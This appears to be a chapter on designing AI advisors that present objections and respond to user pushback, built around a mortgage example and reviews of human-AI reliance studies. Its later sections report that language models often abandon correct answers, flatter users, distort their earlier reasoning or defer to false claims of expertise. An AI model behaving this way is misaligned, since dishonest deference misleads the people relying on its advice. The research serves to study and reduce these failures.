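Most answers don't need justification. Someone who asks which bin takes milk cartons only wants to know the bin, and reasons would slow them down. If the advisor waits to be asked, people who want reasons can get them and everyone else saves time. People may also take an objection better when they have asked for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea.

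Expert-system builders faced the same choice. Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the research in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999) and concluded that explanations matter to users who notice an anomaly, want to learn, or need a particular piece of knowledge to do their part of the task. But people seem not to use explanations that take "too much" effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended making explanations specific to the case and either showing them automatically, where this is relatively unobtrusive, or putting them behind hypertext links.

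More recent results fit this advice. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study read evidence built into the task far more often than participants in Kim and colleagues' study clicked on links.

### Who asks for an objection

Waiting to be asked works badly for people who don't know that anything is missing, such as an owner who has never heard of early repayment charges.

Other people may prefer not to hear objections. Hall and Hart tested this in a 2026 experiment, which Lee describes in the Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026). Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

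People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Feeling that one has learned is weak evidence of learning, as the mismatch between ratings and marks in Eleftheriou and colleagues' study showed, and relationship problems have no set of correct answers to check learning against. But the result suggests that an ordinary chatbot won't challenge people much unless its designer or user asks it to.

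Stanford (2026) describes a related study in which agreeable chatbots made people more convinced that they were right, and people still preferred those chatbots. Someone who has just become more certain is unlikely to press a button to see the best objection.

Requests for objections improve accuracy only if people ask more often when the advice is wrong. In the exam-problem experiment, dual explanations cut acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and of right answers by 6.3 points, compared with one-sided ones. Suppose that people see the objection for a share *s* of wrong answers and a share *t* of right ones, and react to it as those participants did. If the advisor is right with probability *p*, then

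change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *s* × 11.1 − *p* × *t* × 6.3

in percentage points. For an advisor that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Who sees the objection | Wrong answers (*s*) | Right answers (*t*) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | −2.8 points |
| People who ask at random | 30% | 30% | −0.8 points |
| People who ask more when the advice is wrong | 60% | 20% | +0.3 points |

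To break even, people would have to ask for objections about 2.3 times as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right. Kim and colleagues' participants fell far short of this ratio, because they said they were slightly less likely to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer than about a right one. But a follow-up question may not be a request for an objection, and people who know more about the subject may do better. The required ratio is lower where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

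### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking the advice, or of doing the task themselves, against what they expect to gain, and accept the advice if checking doesn't seem worth it. In a simple version, people check when the effort is less than

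expected gain = chance the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the mistake

Suppose a bad mortgage decision would cost £5,000 and reading the contract would reveal half of the advisor's mistakes. An owner who thinks the advisor is wrong one time in ten expects to gain £250 by reading the contract, while one who thinks it is wrong one time in a hundred expects to gain £25. If the reading feels like £50 worth of effort, only the less trusting owner will do it. If the advisor is in fact wrong one time in ten, the trusting owner has reasoned sensibly from a false belief and is the one who most needs to hear objections to the advice.

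Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in a pilot. In some groups it also explained its suggestion by highlighting the path or writing out the steps ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the explained path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake.

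The paper reports most of its results as estimates from a statistical model. Their size suggests they are log odds, and the table converts them on that assumption. For example, cutting the odds of overreliance by a factor of 5.7 would lower its rate from 50% to 15%.

| Change | People compared | Odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by a factor of | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a highlighted path, easy maze | 170 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
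| Add a highlighted path, medium maze | 170 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Add a highlighted path, hard maze | 170 | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Highlight the path instead of writing it out, hard maze | 170 | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Pay 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, hard maze | 114 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

Highlighting clearly helped only in the hard maze, where following a marked path was much less work than solving the puzzle. Written directions, which people had to trace through the maze step by step, did no better than the bare answer at any level of difficulty. Higher pay also made people more careful, as the account predicts.

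In an exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong answers, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice once the mistake is obvious.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations by letting them give up part of their bonus to get one. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions, a difference of about 2 cents (100 credits were worth 10 cents). Stakes this small make it easy to measure a preference, but they are weak evidence of how hard someone would work to check a mortgage.

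A chatbot's reasons are more like the written directions than the highlighted path. They are prose, and the owner has to compare them with a contract, a budget and a guess about the future. They also rarely contain an error as obvious as a path through a wall. An advisor can make checking easier by naming one fact that would reverse the advice and showing where to find it.

Even a good explanation can take too long to read. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. Busy professionals may find a tool's track record more useful than a new explanation for each answer.

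### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tried to get people to put in more effort, using the cognitive forcing designs described earlier. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

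Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs held them back:

- On demand: people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

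| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole decision right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got the whole decision right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance in choosing the ingredient from 64% to 48% (p = .003). The fall from 30% to 26% for the whole decision, including the replacement, was not significant. Even with the forcing designs, people given a wrong suggestion found the right ingredient much less often than people with no AI.

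Accuracy over all the questions hardly changed. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. Because most of the AI's suggestions were right, this small loss cancelled out most of the large gain on the wrong ones.

The on-demand design did not differ significantly from the other two forcing designs, but only about 44 people saw each one, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The on-demand design also hid the suggestion, so anyone who didn't click had to solve the problem alone, which is a strong prompt to think. A chatbot that says "fix the rate" and hides only its reasons gives no such prompt, so the drop in overreliance may not carry over to it.

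Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the differences in ratings were small. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.91 for the ordinary designs and 3.72 for the forcing ones, and willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant, though people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Much of the evidence for the trade-off is that the more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. That correlation could reflect differences between people as well as between designs.

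The researchers also asked whether forcing designs help some people more than others. They used a four-item questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among high scorers (p = .002), but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers, which was not significant. When only the choice of ingredient was counted, the two groups gained almost equally (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). People who dislike hard thinking may therefore notice that a suggestion is wrong but stop before working out the best alternative.

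### Letting the system decide

A system could give counterarguments only when the user is most likely to accept a bad answer. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with laypeople answering science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

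Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses that conflicted with their own first answer, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

In the main test of counterarguments, the AI kept its answer but added one or two reasons it might be wrong. For example, it diagnosed a sick child with laryngitis but added that the pain around one tonsil might suggest tonsillitis. When the AI did this only at moments of high trust, overreliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23% and final accuracy rose by 8 to 20%, and both changes were statistically significant.

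Showing counterarguments every time generally helped less than showing them selectively. With an overconfident AI, highly trusting people did worse when it always showed counterarguments than when it showed none. The paper suggests that people stop evaluating objections that always appear. This is plausible, but each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the significance tests compared selective counterarguments with none, not with constant ones.

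Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test, a ten-second pause before the final answer, with no counterargument, also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did little to make people accept more right answers.

The system used trust ratings that people gave after every problem. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from behaviour and results, using measures such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. The best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings. No method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting high or low trust. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. For now, an advisor using this trigger would have to ask people how much they trust it. Asking seems harmless, since people who rated their trust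 performed about as well as people who did not.

High trust is also an imperfect sign that someone needs an objection, because trusting an excellent advisor is reasonable. The paper acknowledges that trust exceeding the advisor's reliability would be a better signal. The participants could adjust their trust after each answer, but the mortgage owner may wait years to learn whether the advice was good.

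A final test, with 60 people and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, came closer to this better signal. The model answered each question ten times and gave the majority answer. When a user's trust was high, it also showed the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer. When trust was low, it showed reasoning that supported its answer. Overreliance at high trust was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% for people who saw no reasoning, and underreliance at low trust was 44.4%, down from 65.1%. If all ten runs agreed, trusting users saw no objection, so objections appeared only for answers the model was less sure of. A trigger like this has a better chance of meeting the 2.3-to-1 ratio than a button that depends on users becoming suspicious.

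### Defaults for low and high stakes

For low-stakes advice, such as which phone tariff to choose, an answer without reasons is a sensible default. The reasons and the main objection should be one tap away, next to the answer, because Gregor and Benbasat found that people won't go to much trouble to get them. A visible way to check the answer may itself make people more sceptical, since McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that verification tools can have this effect on chatbot users. There is little reason to make people wait for the advice or give their own answer first, since Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs added complexity without improving overall accuracy.

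For a rare, expensive decision like the mortgage, the advisor should ask for the owner's rough view before giving its own. The forcing designs cut overreliance in the choice of ingredient by 16 points, and a similar cut is worth some extra effort when a mistake costs thousands of pounds. The advisor should then raise the early repayment charge unprompted, because an owner who trusts the advice has little reason to ask, and owners take out mortgages too rarely to get used to the warning. The contract clause should appear beside the objection, with the amount and dates marked, since people in the maze studies caught more mistakes when they could see the path than when they had to work it out from text.

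A doctor who sees 50 recommendations a day could easily get used to constant counterarguments like those in *Adjust for Trust*, so an advisor that gives frequent high-stakes advice should show them selectively. It could run each question several times and show an objection when the answers disagree, and add a short pause when the doctor reports very high trust. It should still show any objection about possible serious harm, such as a dangerous drug interaction, even if every run agrees and the doctor hasn't asked.

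## Designing the conversation when the user argues back

The mortgage owner may still disagree after reading the recommendation, the reasons and the objection. If the owner says "I'd rather have a variable rate", the advisor has to either defend its answer or change it, depending on what the owner has just added.

### The moves each side can make

Most replies in such a conversation are one of seven moves. The owner usually makes the first four and the advisor the last three, though either side can make any of them.

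| Move | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why | "Why should I fix?" | Reasons for the recommendation |
| Ask why not the alternative | "Why not a variable rate?" | A comparison of the two |
| Challenge a premise | "Is the loan really transferable?" | Evidence for the premise, or its withdrawal |
| Add a fact | "My employer may send me abroad." | A fresh look at the recommendation |
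| Concede | "You're right, this lender doesn't allow transfers." | A check of everything that relied on the point |
| Narrow the claim | "Then fix for two years instead of five." | A judgement on the new claim |
| Maintain the claim | "I would still fix, because your budget hasn't changed." | Acceptance, or a new reason against it |

A dialogue game is a conversation with rules about who may say what. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) describes one designed for medical experts who must agree on a diagnosis. The game separates three requests that people often make in the same words. Participants ask for an explanation when they accept a statement but don't understand why it is true, a justification when they don't accept it, and a clarification when they don't understand a term.

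An owner who asks "Why is there a charge for leaving early?" probably accepts that the charge exists, so the advisor can explain that the lender loses interest payments it expected to receive. An owner who asks "Why can't I afford a variable rate?" may not accept that the rate is unaffordable. This owner needs to see the figures rather than an explanation of how variable rates work.

### Keeping a record of commitments

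In a dialogue game, whatever a participant asserts becomes a commitment. The participant must stay consistent with it, and defend or withdraw it if someone challenges it. A commitment record lists these assertions for each side. Suppose the owner reads the contract and finds that the lender does not allow transfers:

| Statement | Made by | Status | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £300 rise is more than the £250 of spare income | Advisor | Stands | The recommendation to fix |
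| The loan is transferable | Advisor | Withdrawn | The reply to the repayment charge |
| I may move within two years | Owner | Stands | The objection about the charge |
| Fix for five years | Advisor | Needs a new defence | The owner's decision |

The last column prevents the advisor from conceding a point without working out how that affects its advice. If the advisor withdraws "the loan is transferable", it no longer has a reply to the objection about the repayment charge, and the strength of "fix" in the earlier argument graph falls from 0.66 to 0.52. An advisor that apologised for its mistake and then repeated its advice at full strength would be ignoring that drop.

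The owner's earlier statements are commitments too. If an owner said at the start that a £300 rise would be unaffordable, and now says that higher payments would be no trouble, the advisor should ask whether they have learned something or forgotten something. The advisor should also let the owner withdraw a stated preference without a debate, since people often discover what they want by talking about it.

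Shaheen and colleagues describe two further lists from earlier dialogue systems. A question store holds the premises that someone still has to prove. An understanding store holds the points the user has not yet understood, and the explanation is complete when this store is empty.

A sample conversation among medical specialists shows why an advisor should keep track of unanswered questions. A psychologist suspects depression, but an endocrinologist points to the patient's dry skin and family history and persuades the others that an underactive thyroid is more likely. When the others want to finish, the psychologist refuses because nobody has responded to a proposal to test for T3, a thyroid hormone. The endocrinologist then explains why the test is unnecessary for now, and they close the discussion. A mortgage holder who asked about overpayments six messages ago may not be as persistent,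 so the advisor shouldn't rely on the user to repeat the question.

In the user study, the game met medical experts' needs for collaboration, but this does not show that it would improve diagnoses.

### Which alternative a "why" question has in mind

The unstated alternative in a "why" question is called its foil. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. "Why fix for five years?" also has several possible foils, and each needs a different answer.

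| The owner is wondering about | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| A variable rate | "A £300 rise would be more than you can spare." |
| A two-year fix | "You would have to find a new deal in two years, when rates may be higher." |
| Waiting a few months | "Your current deal ends in three weeks." |

The first answer would not help an owner considering the two-year fix, because that fix would also protect the household from a rise for now.

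Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people guess the foil, which is the alternative a questioner has in mind. They divided 200 people into four groups and gave them all the same 15 short scenes. One group chose the foil, another judged what could happen next, a third judged which alternative was closest to what happened, and the fourth judged what could have happened instead. Judgements about what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand.

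In one scene, Frank wants cooler air and Sally opens a window, though the air conditioning would work better. Before she acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something. Once she has acted, a reader would naturally take "Why did Sally open the window?" to mean "Why didn't she turn on the air conditioning?" The advisor can interpret questions in the same way. If the owner has just mentioned a possible move, "Why five years?" probably means "Why not a shorter deal?"

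Language models were less reliable at this. GPT-5.2 picked the same foil as most people in 10 of the 15 scenes, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 12. Two small models did so in only five and six, and random guessing among the three options would match in about five. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they might do better if they could reason before answering. An advisor can also avoid most of the problem by stating its assumption. If it begins "Compared with a variable rate...", an owner who meant something else can say so.

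The reason for a user's behaviour can be just as hard to guess. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) uses a chatbot that helps people think through major life decisions. The chatbot normally changes the subject when someone has concentrated on one kind of consideration, such as feelings, and neglected others. The researchers made it pause at these moments, describe the pattern and ask the user to explain it.

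In 232 such moments from 62 people, people most often said the focus was deliberate (28%). Others described a personal tendency, such as rationalising bad feelings (20%), or named an emotion, such as guilt (14%). People often had different reasons in conversations that looked the same to the chatbot. The percentages are rough, since language models that repeated the researcher's coding agreed with it only moderately (0.42 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

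An owner who brings up the repayment charge for the third time might be anxious about money or have a job offer they haven't mentioned. The advisor would learn more by asking, "Is there something about your plans that makes this a bigger worry?" than by repeating its reply about the charge.

### When the advisor should change its mind

A user's challenge should change the advisor's confidence only as much as it is evidence that the advice is wrong. The earlier odds formula for explanations, a form of Bayes' rule, gives the size of that change when the challenge is substituted for the explanation.

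Suppose the advisor is 80% confident that fixing is right, which is odds of 4 to 1. If owners ask "Are you sure?" equally often after good and bad advice, the question isn't evidence either way and the confidence stays at 80%. But suppose the owner says that their employer is about to send them abroad. If this is true of 3% of owners for whom fixing is right and 24% of those for whom it is wrong, it is eight times more likely when the advice is wrong. Dividing the odds by eight gives 1 to 2, so the confidence falls to 33%.

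| The owner says | How much likelier if the advice is wrong | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | No likelier | 80% |
| "I think variable is better." | 1.5 times | 73% |
| "My employer is sending me abroad." | 8 times | 33% |
| The same fact again, more firmly | No likelier | Still 33% |

The second row assumes that there are only two options, that owners are right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent of the advisor's. An opinion without reasons is therefore weak evidence, but it should count for more when the person giving it knows the subject well.

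At 33%, the advisor should stop recommending a five-year fix. It doesn't have to switch to a variable rate, because a narrower claim may still hold, such as fixing with a lender that charges nothing for leaving early. At 80%, the best answer to "Are you sure?" is something like "Fairly sure, but I'd change my mind if you expected to move abroad." With this answer, the advisor keeps its claim and tells the owner which fact would change it.

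The owner could be wrong about a fact. If they say the loan is not transferable but may have misread the contract, the advisor should give that claim less weight until someone has checked the clause. But an owner who says "I hate being tied to a lender" is the best authority on their own preferences, so the advisor should accept this and work out whether it changes the answer.

Asking "Are you sure?" can also lead to a justified change by prompting the advisor to check its work. If the advisor finds that it used last year's income, the error rather than the question is a good reason to change the advice.

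### What happened when people challenged models in 2025

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that language models were often persuaded for the wrong reasons. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then challenged each model with a different answer taken from another model. The models' original answers were right about half the time, and whenever one was wrong, the challenge proposed the correct answer.

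Models switched their answers 84.5% of the time when told simply "The answer should be C." They switched 56.1% of the time after a formal challenge that included another model's full reasoning, and 24.1% of the time after the same challenge without the reasoning. Including the reasoning made the formal challenge more persuasive, but still much less persuasive than the casual assertion.

Tone may not be the whole explanation, because only the formal challenges told the model to take its earlier analysis into account. A model could also have read "The answer should be C" as an instruction about what to write.

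Models were always more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones. Whether that made them more accurate depends on how often they were right to begin with. If *p* is the share of challenged answers that are right, *g* the share of right answers the model gives up, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *g*

The last two columns below apply this formula to the study's averages.

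| Challenge | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change if 50% were right | Change if 80% were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | +9 points | −42 points |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | +11 points | −21 points |
| Formal, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | +11 points | −23 points |
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | +8 points | −7 points |
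| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | +12 points | −14 points |

In the last row, the model judged its own answer against the other one in a single message, instead of receiving the second from a user. Kim and Khashabi recommend this for people who want to correct a model, and it gave the largest gain when half the answers were wrong. But if a model is right 80% of the time, every kind of challenge would make it less accurate, even if the user always knew the correct answer when the model was wrong.

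The 80% should be the advisor's accuracy on the answers users dispute, not on all its answers. If users mostly object to bad advice, an advisor that is right 90% of the time overall may be right on only half of the disputed answers. With "The answer should be C", the break-even point is about 55%.

The models also responded to the quality of the arguments. When another model scored a sample of them out of 25, successful challenges scored on average 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning, and failed ones scored 2.6 points lower.

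The way the models gave in also makes the argument hard to follow. They seldom apologised, and instead distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. A commitment record would make this visible. An advisor that switched from "fix" to "variable" would have to withdraw its claim about the £250 of spare income or explain why it no longer mattered.

### Sycophancy and stubbornness in newer models

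Current models vary widely in how reliably they confirm a correct answer when a user says it is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models as tutors in statics, the branch of engineering that deals with forces on structures at rest. Each model saw a student's correct solution along with a question asserting that the solution was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution 98.5% of the time, but GLM-5.3-Flash did so only 46.5%.

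Some of those failures came from models that could not solve the problem. But even on problems they had solved, the open-weight models (those anyone can download) rejected the student's correct work 34.6% of the time. The rate ranged from 20.0% for MiniMax-M3 to 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash. So a company can't assume that a model good at a subject will also stick to its answers.

A UNESCO and University College London report from November 2026 found the same weakness on climate questions. According to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), all 15 models in the report's experiment gave up a significant share of their correct answers under pushback, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with plain disagreement, a false claim of expertise, and invented evidence. One of the three models gave way. According to his title, ChatGPT stopped correcting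 him once he claimed to be a scientist. His test included only 27 conversations, so it is more an illustration than a ranking of the models.

The limit on reply length also affects how a model responds to a challenge. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models could not finish reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppressed the other. When models had enough room to reason, the two became distinct, and self-correction became the larger effect. As noted earlier, asking "Are you sure?" is useful if it leads the model to check its work, so an advisor that must answer a challenge in one short line may lose that benefit.

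Telling the model not to defer to the user can make it stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a claim from the user and the same claim from a source described as reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models less willing to accept the reliable source. The drop in accepting the user's claims correlated closely with the drop in accepting the source's, at 0.87 for four leading models and 0.90 for two small open-weight models, where the researchers also adjusted the models' internal activity directly. The two drops rose and fell together but were not necessarily equally large, so some fixes may still do more good than harm.

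Suppressing sycophancy in an AI advisor can also make it resist relevant evidence. A mortgage advisor with this problem would resist an owner who merely insisted on a variable rate, but might also resist one who pasted in the clause that forbids transfers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures two kinds of change separately: unsupported yielding, which is giving up a right answer when the user pushes back with no new information, and rational updating, which is correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. A good fix reduces the first without reducing the second. A test that only challenges right answers can't check for this, because it would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers.

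*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) measures both sycophancy and stubbornness with a single question. Suppose a model's original answer is "fix", the user insists on "variable", and a document supports "wait". A sycophantic model then answers "variable", a stubborn one "fix", and one that follows the evidence "wait". The paper's proposed remedy is to steer the model's attention (the mechanism that controls how strongly each part of the text affects the output) away from pressure and towards evidence.

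However, the documents in that test are deliberately false, so a model that recognises a false document and keeps its true answer counts as stubborn. That scoring makes sense for an advisor that should trust its lender's current contract over what it learned in training, but Illingworth's test with invented evidence suggests it makes less sense for one that reads whatever users paste in.

Many arguments about a mortgage have no right answer, which may make an advisor's tendency to agree with the user harder to notice. The model in the donation experiment, for example, usually affirmed what people were already doing. An advisor can at least say whether it changed its recommendation because of a fact, a preference or neither.

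### What conversation does to users

A chat lets users cross-examine the advisor, as a judge can in a consultancy. This is meant to help them understand the advice better and notice when it is wrong.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they first answered alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Four of the five groups could also explore explanations, such as which facts mattered most and what would reverse the prediction. One group used a dashboard, one a scripted chat, one a scripted chat that referred to the facts they had relied on, and one a free conversation with an agent based on GPT-4.

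| Explanations | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

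The differences in understanding and trust between chat and the dashboard were not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says chat improved both. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups either (p = .059). Every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by copying the AI.

The clearest result is in the third column. People who talked to GPT-4 spent the longest asking questions and were the most likely to abandon right answers after bad advice, significantly more so than people who used the dashboard. The exact rates are uncertain because each person saw only about three wrong predictions, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the others.

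The GPT-4 group also scored lowest on the study's objective measure of understanding, which compared the three facts people said had most influenced their own decision with the facts that most influenced the AI. Someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it would score badly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor understanding.

A chatbot's manner alone may make people less wary. McVerry reports that the more conversational a chatbot was, the less people penalized it for being a machine, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers suggest that an answer to a person's own question seems tailored to them, and the mortgage owner gets such an answer every time they object.

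*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat helps people find an AI's mistakes. Its 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. For example, the model predicted that more people would cycle in high winds. Everyone saw charts of how the model used each input. Half could also ask a chatbot about the charts, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers removed the chatbot and the page for the final test.

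| | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (the model's was 120.6) | 100.7 rentals | 97.9 rentals |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Model's weak spots identified | 34% | 31% |

Both groups beat the model, but none of the differences between them was significant. Kruschel and colleagues think a much larger sample would not change this, because the differences were so small. That is too confident, since a study of 42 people can easily miss a useful effect. Participants' modest use of the help may better explain the result. A chatbot can't help people who don't think of a question to ask, but a good list of questions gives them some.

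In both experiments people could question the AI, but nothing they said could change its prediction. Ma and colleagues' 2025 work on Human-AI Deliberation proposes a more equal exchange. Tarvirdians and colleagues describe the resulting system, Deliberative AI, as a process in which a person and an AI deliberate to resolve conflicting views about the decision.

For the mortgage, the owner and advisor might each rate the budget, the price and the chance of moving, then discuss only the ratings that differ. If they agree about the budget but not the move, the owner can explain their plans and the advisor can update its rating. This would make it harder for either side to win by insisting, because each would have to say which rating had changed. The risk in the GPT-4 chat would remain, since a fluent advisor could also talk the owner out of a correct rating.

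### When the advisor contradicts the user

People's reactions vary more when an AI disagrees with them than when it agrees. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a spoken AI assistant, people's confidence rose by 0.96 scale points when the AI agreed with them but fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. The small average fall combines people who kept their answer and became moderately less sure of it with people who adopted the AI's answer and were about as sure of it as they had been of their own.

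The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of bias, because an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gain after confirmation. That is true of confidence in the original answer, but people who switch are reporting confidence in a new one. In the earlier example, a user who is right 80% of the time should be 69% sure of a 90%-accurate advisor's answer after it disagrees. If the advisor were right 98% of the time, the user should be 92% sure, which is more confident than before the disagreement. Whether people's confidence was reasonable therefore depends on how accurate they thought the AI was, and whether they were right about that.

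Users also think somewhat less of an advisor that disagrees with them, which fits the preference for validating chatbots. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday topics with an AI in one of four styles: ordinary, objective, and two degrees of sycophancy. They rated the objective version lower on respect than the other three. The ordinary version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version.

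People's confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, whichever version they talked to. But the odds that someone's confidence fell were about five times as high with the objective version as with the ordinary one. That estimate is very imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 13.6), and the study did not establish whether the people who became less sure had been wrong. If they had, the lower rating for respect may be worth accepting.

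Some people change their minds more readily than others. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, the trolley experiment described earlier, 39% of people aged 65 or over reversed their judgement on diverting the trolley, compared with 23% of people under 30. On pushing someone in front of it, the figures were 41% and 32%. The overall age difference in reversals was not quite significant (p = .08), but older people's ratings changed significantly more on the diverting dilemma. Older people who reversed their judgement on the pushing dilemma scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not.

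Age may not be the cause, because only 12% of the older participants had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger ones. The study also can't show how many people would have changed their minds just from answering twice, because everyone saw a counterargument. The arguments were recordings of ChatGPT's text that participants read aloud, so nobody could reply.

Neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who would reverse their answer. People who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse on both dilemmas, and people who were less confident in their initial answer were more likely to reverse on the first dilemma. An advisor could therefore ask how sure users are before contradicting them, and take more care with those who are torn, because they may give way to a weak argument.

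The advisor could also ask an owner who changes their mind which point persuaded them. If the owner names the contract clause, a partner or broker can check that reason. If the owner can say only that the advisor seemed certain, they should probably wait a day before signing.
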